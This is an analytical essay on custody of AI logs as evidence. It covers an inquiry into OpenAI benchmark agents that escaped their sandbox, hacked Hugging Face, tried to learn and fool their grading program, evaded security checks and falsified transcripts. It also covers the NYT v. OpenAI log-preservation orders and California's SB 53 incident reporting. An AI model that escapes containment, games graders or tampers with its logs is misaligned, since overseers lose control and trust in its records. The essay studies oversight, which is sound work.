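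OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced it on 21 July. Its staff had seen earlier signs. In late May an internal team observed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were passing messages through Artifactory. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents brought Artifactory down, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later.

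OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. The company concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response. Only OpenAI could see those signals, so no one else could have acted on them.

### The terms of the inquiry

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on 29 July that Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, would answer seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The researchers concluded that it had, because an agent with an impossible task tends to search widely for ways to cheat. This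 finding is useful, but it also draws attention to a benchmark that other people designed and away from how OpenAI trained its models.

The agreement excluded all other questions, so the researchers could not assess how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.

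OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. It told the researchers that it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator control of Artifactory that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. Hugging Face reports that it shut the agents out on 13 July, which supports the end date. These dates suit an inquiry into what happened to Hugging Face, but they are much less suitable for an inquiry into OpenAI. They omit the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the events of 19 July, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The missed warnings of 27 June and 5 July fell within the dates, but the seven questions did not cover OpenAI's response to them.

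OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report except the inquiry's broad scope and terms. To protect its intellectual property, it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning. The private version had more than 100, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers would have learned of a damaging cut from this statement, but only the researchers and OpenAI know what was cut.

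The researchers had few of the powers of custody beyond reading data. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI ran the searches that determined what they saw. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, and said that its own researchers had no access to it.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. METR could probably have paid for these itself, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but a university group might not be able to afford them. Even if METR had paid, the researchers would still have depended on OpenAI, which also let them process ten times as much text per minute and switched off filters that had blocked their work on cybersecurity material. No other company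 could have made these changes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How the evidence grew over three visits

The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back after each of their first two drafts described gaps in the data.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | Too little time and information for confident conclusions |
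| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Transcripts covered most of the agents' activity on the board |

There are far more entries than messages because agents split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them. The full set of entries arrived late on the last day of the first visit.

OpenAI had assembled the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the flaws that the agents exploited. On 3 August the researchers proposed a much broader collection, but said they could continue with what they had if they described its limits clearly. OpenAI chose to continue, saying that gathering everything would take substantial extra time.

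During the second visit, the researchers tested how complete the transcripts were by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and having AI agents search the transcripts for each message's author. The agents found the author for only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then repeated the search with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. After allowing for authors the search had missed, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

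For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. There were 1,196, some of which the researchers already had. The researchers sampled another 100 messages and found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more. They concluded that agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The transcripts recorded a little over 90% of it, because many had gaps or ended early.

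Finding 99 authors in a sample of 100 is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true share as low as about 94.6%. A larger sample would narrow that range, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. Comparing them can reveal a missing transcript but not activity absent from both, however large the sample. Agents also communicated in other places, and the researchers relied mostly on OpenAI's estimate that at least 95% of Artifactory traffic went through the main board.

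The researchers saw no sign that OpenAI had redacted anything from the transcripts. Deliberate removal would have been hard to hide, because the agents read and discussed each other's messages in their own transcripts.

The additional transcripts also changed the findings. They showed that "PHASEONE", a term that recurred on the board, was the name of an agent, usually one that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. The researchers had assumed it was a stage in some large project. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes a post in which Greenblatt wrote that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" once it had the fuller data. This shift is unsurprising, since OpenAI had picked the earlier transcripts for signs of a break-in. Before the attack, most activity on the board was aimed at fooling the program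 that the agents expected to grade them, and a search for intrusion would have missed much of it.

The researchers did not receive all the evidence. OpenAI told them that it erased all the messages on an earlier board when it switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory on 6 July. OpenAI wrote in its report that it preserved the old copy's storage, so the messages may survive there. The researchers saw one transcript from before the switch and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

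The transcripts also lacked the times of individual actions, which might be needed to establish who knew what and when. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated the times from moments when an agent had checked the clock. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times and found a median error of 12 seconds, although the worst estimate was wrong by about nine hours.

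### Using an OpenAI model to read the logs

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes). Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the three people then checked selected passages by hand.

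The researchers caught several mistakes by their analysis agents. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too alarming.

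This weakness matters most for judging whether agents concealed their actions. The researchers' scans found many agents trying to get past automated security checks, but very few that seemed to be hiding from people. The low number is reassuring only if Sol would have recognised and reported stronger cases. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra said the researchers do not believe the model deceived them but cannot confirm this.

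Wijk and colleagues say that a similar inquiry without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had, which seems right given the volume of text. Repeating their main scans with a different model might still have been a useful check, because a bias peculiar to Sol would have been easier to spot. If they had run a freely downloadable model on OpenAI's computers, no competitor would have seen the transcripts.

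### What Hugging Face's own records added

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's help, when the language models it uses to sort through its security data flagged a suspicious combination of signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack log of more than 17,000 events. At that point OpenAI had not yet realised that its agents were responsible. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

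The two companies' records together identified the attacker. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials in response to the attack. It also told OpenAI that it had found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its own investigation. If Hugging Face had kept no logs, OpenAI would have had a list of stolen credentials but little independent evidence of how the agents had used them.

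On 27 July Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Willison (2026), a programmer, noted the next day that OpenAI had still not explained in detail how its agents escaped. OpenAI published its full technical report in late August. Until then, the public had a fuller account from Hugging Face than from OpenAI.

The timeline reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Fortune (2026) reports that most failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the analysis at Hugging Face, told the magazine that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it used a setting that simulates the command without carrying it out. This evidence of restraint is valuable because it comes from the logs of the victim, which had much less interest than OpenAI in describing OpenAI's models as careful.

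Hugging Face had more trouble getting help from AI than the invited researchers did. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face tried to use leading models over the internet, but they refused to process the evidence because their safeguards misclassified it as an attack. Hugging Face used its own analysis agents instead. A developer that controls the best tools for reading a log can therefore affect an investigation even when someone else holds the log.

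Hugging Face could not tell from its records why the agents attacked, because OpenAI held their messages and reasoning. The two reports based on OpenAI's data give different explanations. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grading program worked, and that many already believed their tasks had no legitimate solution. Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then go looking for the surveillance footage. The researchers' interpretation is more worrying because it suggests the agents were trying to defeat oversight as well as cheat.

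The reports also differ on how far the records can be trusted. The researchers found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both could be correct if those logs differ from the ones the researchers received, or if OpenAI did not observe the cases the researchers found. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

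As a result, much of what the public knows about OpenAI's performance, including the missed warnings and the events of 19 July, comes from OpenAI alone. The company hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings. It also disclosed embarrassing facts, which makes its account more credible, but readers cannot tell whether it left out others.

### Who controlled the inquiry

Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders and describe the three researchers as among the most respected in their field. They object that a company with personal, institutional and financial interests in the outcome "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". flyingpenguin's *METR DFIR Role*, a harsher critique, treats placing researchers inside a developer as a conflict of interest in itself. It also points out that policymakers received conclusions but no data to check them against.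 That criticism holds even if the researchers were honest, because nobody else can repeat their analysis.

Wijk and colleagues answer that OpenAI widened their access when they asked. It shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, its staff were forthcoming, and the researchers call the exercise an excellent precedent. The chronology partly supports them. OpenAI did not provide the broader collection in early August, but it provided something close to it after a draft stated that the existing transcripts covered a minority of the attack. The researchers' freedom to describe the gaps in their evidence seems to have given them some leverage. But they could not compel OpenAI to produce anything, and neither the date range nor the list of questions expanded.

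METR depends on good relations with developers, and the researchers worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They acknowledge that these considerations affected decisions they made during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive claims. This unusually candid disclosure describes a mild form of capture risk. OpenAI had little to lose from a lenient monitor, unlike the farmers who paid Valencia's ditch-riders.

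METR's other work creates the same incentive. In May it published a study of 44 incidents of agent misbehaviour, using internal models and confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A developer that felt mistreated over one incident could withdraw from the next study.

Cotra has argued that the public should not have to rely on companies to invite investigators voluntarily, and told Axios that the industry needs rules that are "enforced uniformly and fairly". If every developer had to admit investigators after a serious incident, regardless of whether it also had to report the incident to the authorities, investigators would have less reason to fear not being invited back. METR says its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony on the attack to the US Senate on 30 September.

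On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR had published a proposal for how such inquiries should work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access that it calls for, most of which the researchers at OpenAI did not fully have:

- **The models.** Investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. The researchers could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model.
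- **The transcripts.** Investigators should have complete transcripts, or the environments they need to reconstruct what happened. The researchers eventually had a nearly complete set for one week.
- **The staff.** Investigators should be able to interview employees. The researchers spoke with nine of OpenAI's in some depth.
- **The training data.** Investigators should be able to search it with automated classifiers to find out how often similar behaviour occurred during training. The researchers' agreement excluded this subject.
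- **Ablation experiments.** For the most thorough inquiries, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. The agreement excluded this too.

METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. OpenAI searched its own training records and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the main model. This may be the most important finding about the cause of the attack, but no outside investigator has checked it under the terms of the METR and Redwood inquiry.

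Wider access would also carry risks. Training data contain trade secrets, and anyone who reran the main model would need a much stronger sandbox than the one its agents escaped from. OpenAI has kept the model in restricted storage, so a later inquiry could examine it under suitable precautions, but only with OpenAI's permission.

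## ChatGPT conversations kept under a court order

A court can order a developer to hand over its logs without the developer's permission. In the copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI in December 2023, two federal judges in Manhattan stopped OpenAI from deleting users' conversations and later made it hand over a sample of 20 million of them. The Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of copying millions of articles to train its models, and say that ChatGPT reproduces some of those articles for people who have not paid for them. The conversations are evidence for the second claim, although nearly all the people who wrote them have nothing to do with the case.

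### The order to stop deleting

When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, it disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI normally erases its own copy within 30 days. In January 2025 the publishers asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who manages the evidence, to make OpenAI keep everything. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May she still had no clear answer, and the publishers had sent a letter suggesting that the number of deleted chats was significant. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if the user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

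OpenAI held tens of billions of conversations, far too many to examine, so the two sides would have to study a sample. Wang was concerned that deleted chats might differ from the rest, so losing them could skew the sample. In a second *Order*, Wang gave the example of a user who gets around the Times's paywall through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the searches. If 100 conversations in every million reproduced an article, and users deleted half of those but only a tenth of the others, a sample of what remained would contain about 56 such conversations per million.

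OpenAI (2025) objected that this was speculation. It argued that the publishers had no evidence that ordinary users read articles through ChatGPT, let alone that they tried to hide it, and had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims. It added that Wang's reasoning did not apply to business customers who connect their own software to its models, because they cannot delete individual logs. That last point seems right, but Wang still kept those customers' logs under the order.

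Sidney Stein, the district judge who reviews Wang's rulings, left the order in place on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. OpenAI was right about the lack of evidence, but continued deletion would have destroyed the best way to find any.

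According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most business customers' own software, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions. It also had no effect on customers with zero data retention agreements, because OpenAI never stores their conversations. A preservation order can therefore apply only to what the developer has chosen to record.

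OpenAI put the saved chats in a separate system that, by its account, only a small, audited team of its legal and security staff could open. The publishers had no access to it. The order stopped OpenAI and its users from deleting the chats but left the evidence with OpenAI, the defendant. Users had little say, and the court rejected one motion to intervene, on procedural grounds. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang repeatedly said at a hearing on 27 May that the data would not become public and that the order was not permanent.

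OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The two sides agreed the terms in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the US District Court for the Southern District of New York issued on 9 October. OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to almost 90 websites that the publishers had named, many of them apparently news sites. The agreement sets no date for erasing any of this, so an American who deleted a chat in June 2025 could not know when OpenAI would erase it.

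### The dispute over 20 million conversations

OpenAI says the publishers first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The dispute then narrowed to 20 million, which OpenAI drew at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) says the company offered instead to search the sample for text from the publishers' articles and hand over only the matching conversations, or to provide general data on how people had used ChatGPT. The publishers rejected these offers, which would have left them relying on OpenAI to find evidence against itself. OpenAI's first search for transcripts of the Hugging Face attack later showed how much such a search can miss, even when a company is cooperating.

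In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She reasoned that conversations containing none of the publishers' text could still matter because OpenAI relies on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. One factor in fair use is whether the copying harms the market for the original. The whole sample could show whether people ask ChatGPT for the news, which would help the publishers, or mostly for things like recipes and computer code, which would help OpenAI.

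*When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) lists the three safeguards that Wang considered sufficient to protect privacy: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the publishers could do with the data. Only the publishers' outside lawyers and technical consultants would see the conversations. Stein upheld Wang's decision on 5 January 2026, finding it "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the company complied, and that its access controls are meant to stop the publishers from copying or printing irrelevant data.

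The law firm Anderson Kill points out that the sample excludes deleted and temporary chats. The sample also ends in November 2024, whereas the chats that OpenAI saved under the preservation order date from April 2025 onwards, so overriding users' deletions for months did not make it more representative. Any incriminating chats that users deleted in 2023 were already gone by the time of the order.

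In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs predate a filter that OpenAI installed to stop its models from reproducing protected books and articles.

In July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting or compressing billions of conversations, some of them after Wang's order, and for redacting the 20 million conversations so heavily that they were "unusable". They count about 19 billion automated redactions, or an average of 950 per conversation. OpenAI called the accusations of hiding evidence false and said the publishers were seeking irrelevant private conversations. If the publishers' count is right, being able to redact the records was almost as useful to OpenAI as being able to delete them.

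The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample and to treat as established that complete logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying. OpenAI still relied on the sample in October. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises a brief in which the company says that its expert found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction in the 20 million chats, and that the publishers' experts found similarly low rates.

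Twenty-four in 20 million is 1.2 per million, or about 12,000 for every ten billion conversations. The true rate could be higher, because the sample lacks deleted chats, the count leaves out close paraphrases, and a redaction in the middle of a copied paragraph might hide a match. Even so, a rate this low makes it seem unlikely that large numbers of people used ChatGPT to read whole articles for free. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that the judge had not yet decided whether the training was fair use.

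### Why removing names does not make a conversation anonymous

OpenAI's redaction software looks for names, passwords and other private details. It may leave in the story a person told, which can be enough to identify them.

A hypothetical vet asks ChatGPT to help with a letter. She says that she moved in March to an island with one ferry a day, took over the practice of a man who had died, and has a daughter at a school with 14 pupils. She adds that she has epilepsy and hasn't told her colleagues. Then she asks how to leave her husband. The software blanks out her name, the island and the practice, but any islander who read the rest would recognize her and learn about her illness and her marriage.

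A stranger could find her by elimination. If the country has 30,000 vets and one in 1,000 works on a small island, 30 candidates remain. If a tenth of those arrived this year, three remain, and the detail about her daughter would probably identify her. Software could also remove mentions of the ferry, the school and the dead predecessor, but a researcher would then learn very little from the conversation. Heavier redaction protects users but also destroys evidence, so it is hard to tell from a redaction count alone whether a developer was being careful or obstructive.

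In 2006, the Times itself identified a person from search records that had no names attached. AOL, an internet company, had published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, replacing each name with a number. Two Times reporters traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, using searches that included people with a particular surname and landscapers in a Georgia town. The number helped them because it linked all her searches. A random sample of separate conversations gives a reader less to combine, though people tell a chatbot far more in one conversation than they type into a search box.

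Wang's protective order probably protects the vet more than the redaction does. A lawyer for the Times has no reason to look for her and could face penalties for misusing what she wrote, but the order would not restrain a thief who copied the files. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objects that the users weren't asked or even notified. The vet could not have argued that her conversation was irrelevant, because she would not have known it was in the sample.

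### How Clio and OpenAI's usage study summarise logs

Developers can also analyse conversations themselves and publish only the totals. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe a system that Anthropic built to find out how people use its model Claude without having staff read their chats. It works in stages:

1. Claude reads each conversation and writes a short summary of what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
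2. Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm then sorts them into groups.
3. Claude reads examples from each group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
4. Clio discards any group with too few users or conversations.
5. Claude checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify someone.
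6. Clio arranges the groups under broader headings for analysts to browse.

Clio might group the vet's chat with thousands of others under a heading such as "advice on ending a marriage". Claude would remove the mention of the ferry at the first stage, and if it missed it, later stages could still remove it. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

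Discarding small groups protects people with unusual problems, but it can also hide rare dangers. If the minimum were 50 users and 12 people were using Claude to plan a new kind of attack, their group would never appear in the results. The 24 verbatim copies in the Times case could be left out in the same way, although a search designed to find them could still count them.

Clio can reveal patterns that no single log contains. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, though no single conversation broke its rules. Anthropic then removed the accounts, so its staff must have had some way to trace the pattern back to individual users. The developer may therefore be able to look at individual users' activity even when the published results protect their privacy.

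Anthropic has since made Clio a regular research tool. The company's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, matched more than four million conversations to job tasks. A June 2025 study of 4.5 million conversations classed 2.9% as seeking emotional support, advice or companionship.

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. Software removed personal details, and a language model then classified messages by topic, purpose and whether they concerned work. None of the researchers read the messages. They tested the classifier by comparing its labels with those people gave to messages in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year.

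The team also needed employment data on about 130,000 users to study occupations. It combined the two sources in a secure data room, a system in which researchers can run calculations but cannot open individual records. They could export only figures covering at least 100 people.

The sample omitted deleted conversations, banned accounts, users who gave their age as under 18 and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their chats. These exclusions are sensible for a study of ordinary use, but an overseer would want mostly the excluded records, because banned accounts are an obvious place to look for serious misuse and Wang's paywall example concerned the chats that users delete.

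### What outsiders cannot verify

Both teams published the instructions they gave their models, so anyone can try them on other conversations. But outsiders cannot confirm that the developer drew the sample as it described, ran those instructions on it and reported every result. They also cannot see what was in the discarded groups, or whether the developer did a second analysis that it did not report.

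An auditor could check the totals without taking any conversations away by drawing the sample and running the published instructions on the developer's own computers. The developer would still have to show that the logs were complete. Planting test conversations would not help as much. If a study samples one conversation in 100,000, an outsider who planted 1,000 would have about a 1% chance that any of them would be in the sample.

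Even a court can struggle to establish what a developer can do with its logs. In May 2025 Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI engineer, said in a sworn declaration that the company had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers say that his testimony in April 2026 contradicted this. According to them, OpenAI already had two de-identified sets, of about 10 million and 78 million conversations, and had searched them for copied material. The two sets add up to 88 million, the number of logs covered by Wang's March order, which suggests that they are the same logs. The publishers needed at least 14 motions and 11 hearings to reach this point, and OpenAI still disputes their account.

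Few outsiders could afford such a legal fight. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the Times has spent more than $28 million on litigation against AI companies, including a separate case against Perplexity. The litigation did allow a kind of checking that neither Clio nor OpenAI's usage study offers, because OpenAI's opponents have the same 20 million chats in which it claims to have found 24 copies, and they have every reason to look for more.

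### Long retention, short retention and aggregate reports

The longer a developer keeps its logs, the more reliable they are as evidence and the more a thief can steal, but these two effects grow at different rates. Suppose incidents take 60 days on average to come to light, with the same chance of discovery every day. If the developer erases logs after *T* days, the share of incidents whose logs still exist when the incident is discovered is 1 − e^(−*T*/60).

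| Logs kept for | Incidents with surviving logs | Conversations exposed in a theft |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 39% | 30 days' worth |
| 90 days | 78% | 90 days' worth |
| 180 days | 95% | 180 days' worth |

Extending retention from 30 days to 90 doubles the surviving evidence and triples the exposure. A further extension to 180 days adds only about a fifth more evidence while doubling the exposure. In practice, some incidents take much longer to surface, and a copyright case can concern chats from years earlier, so no fixed period of reasonable length would preserve all the relevant evidence. Legislators who set minimum retention periods, such as those in the EU's AI Act, have to strike this balance for many kinds of system at once.

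Besides the risk of theft, long retention means that governments can demand stored conversations, as they have demanded telephone records, and that employees or contractors may read them. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users filed a proposed class action in September 2026 alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without consent. As written, OpenAI's rules for the chats it saved under the court order were much stricter.

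Short retention protects users from all of these people, but it increases capture risk. A developer that doesn't want an investigation can follow its privacy policy and wait for the logs to be deleted. Outsiders would find it hard to object, because the same policy protects the vet on her island. A duty to save the relevant logs as soon as a serious incident comes to light would remove much of this advantage, provided that someone other than the developer could trigger it.

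Aggregate reports are the hardest to abuse, since a thief would learn almost nothing about any individual from them. They are reliable for measuring common uses, such as the share of messages about work, but weak for rare events. They also leave the most room for capture, because the developer chooses the question, runs the analysis and decides whether to publish. They are a good supplement to the underlying logs, but a regulator that received only aggregate reports would have no evidence to challenge them with.

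A narrower preservation order might have reduced the conflict between deletion and evidence. The October 2025 agreement required OpenAI to keep new logs only from accounts linked to named websites, which spared hundreds of millions of other users. That approach would have missed an individual reader evading a paywall, but it suited a dispute about 1.2 conversations in a million far better.

Courts may be able to read fewer ChatGPT conversations in the future. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it planned to encrypt messages on users' devices so that even OpenAI could not read them. A judge could still order the company to keep the encrypted messages, but would need the users' keys to read them.

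## Incident reports to state and federal agencies in the United States

A lawsuit can force a developer to disclose its logs, but it takes years and costs millions of dollars. Incident reporting is supposed to be quicker and cheaper. The developer tells a public agency what went wrong soon after finding out, and the agency then has custody of the report. California built the first American system of this kind for frontier AI, with one state office as custodian. Three federal agencies added voluntary guidance in October 2026.

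### What developers must tell California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or Cal OES. The duty applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Four kinds of event qualify:

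1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or copies them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

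A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

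These definitions leave wide gaps. If a foreign spy copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it to Cal OES unless the theft led to injury, death or a catastrophe.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but this may be the police instead of Cal OES. Because the 15 days are counted from discovery, a developer with poor monitoring has longer to report. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months, which a deadline of 15 days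 from discovery would have done little to shorten.

The report can be very short. Cal OES must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. SB 53 does not require the report to name the model or contain the redacted logs that Ezell and colleagues would include. It also does not require the developer to preserve logs of an incident. Its only retention rule requires developers who black out part of a published safety document to keep the original for five years. Cal OES therefore holds a summary, and any supporting evidence stays with the developer.

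Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES only has to review the reports that developers send. Its page on the law, formally the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a confidential portal that also accepts summaries of catastrophic risks from the internal use of models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

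### Who may read the reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, which otherwise lets anyone request documents from state agencies. The Legislature said that publishing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES and the state's Attorney General may send reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. These recipients do not include the victim of an incident, other developers or independent researchers.

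Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity will be difficult because so few companies train frontier models. If there were two incidents in a year, almost any useful detail could reveal which companies were involved, so Cal OES might publish little more than the count. A count of zero would be even harder to interpret, because it could mean either that nothing happened or that nobody reported it.

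The penalties give developers only a weak reason to report. A court can impose up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the fine does not apply to them. Only the Attorney General can bring a case.

Outsiders can more easily check the documents that SB 53 requires companies to publish. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. A large developer must follow its own published safety framework, so a missing document may be a violation that anyone can spot, while no watchdog could notice a missing incident report in the same way.

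### Why the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify

At a legislative hearing on 10 August about the break-in by OpenAI's agents, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The news site Mission Local reported his testimony in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Three of the four categories did not apply, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. Whether the fourth, about deception, applied is less clear. LawAI, a group that studies AI law, thinks the attack may meet some of the category's conditions but doubts that it meets them all.

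ExploitGym measured hacking skill and was not designed to elicit deception, so the exception for tests probably would not have helped OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues also found that many agents tried to get past automated security checks and that some falsified parts of their transcripts. It is harder to judge whether the incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that stealing four code repositories is little evidence of a model's capacity for mass harm. A critic could reply that about 700 agents joined an attack that nobody ordered, and that a much more damaging attack might start the same way.

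Settling this would require the agents' transcripts, and on 10 August few people outside OpenAI had seen any. Even the researchers from METR and Redwood were missing most of them. Snow may have been right, but a custodian who receives only summaries has to accept much of the developer's judgement about whether an event meets the threshold.

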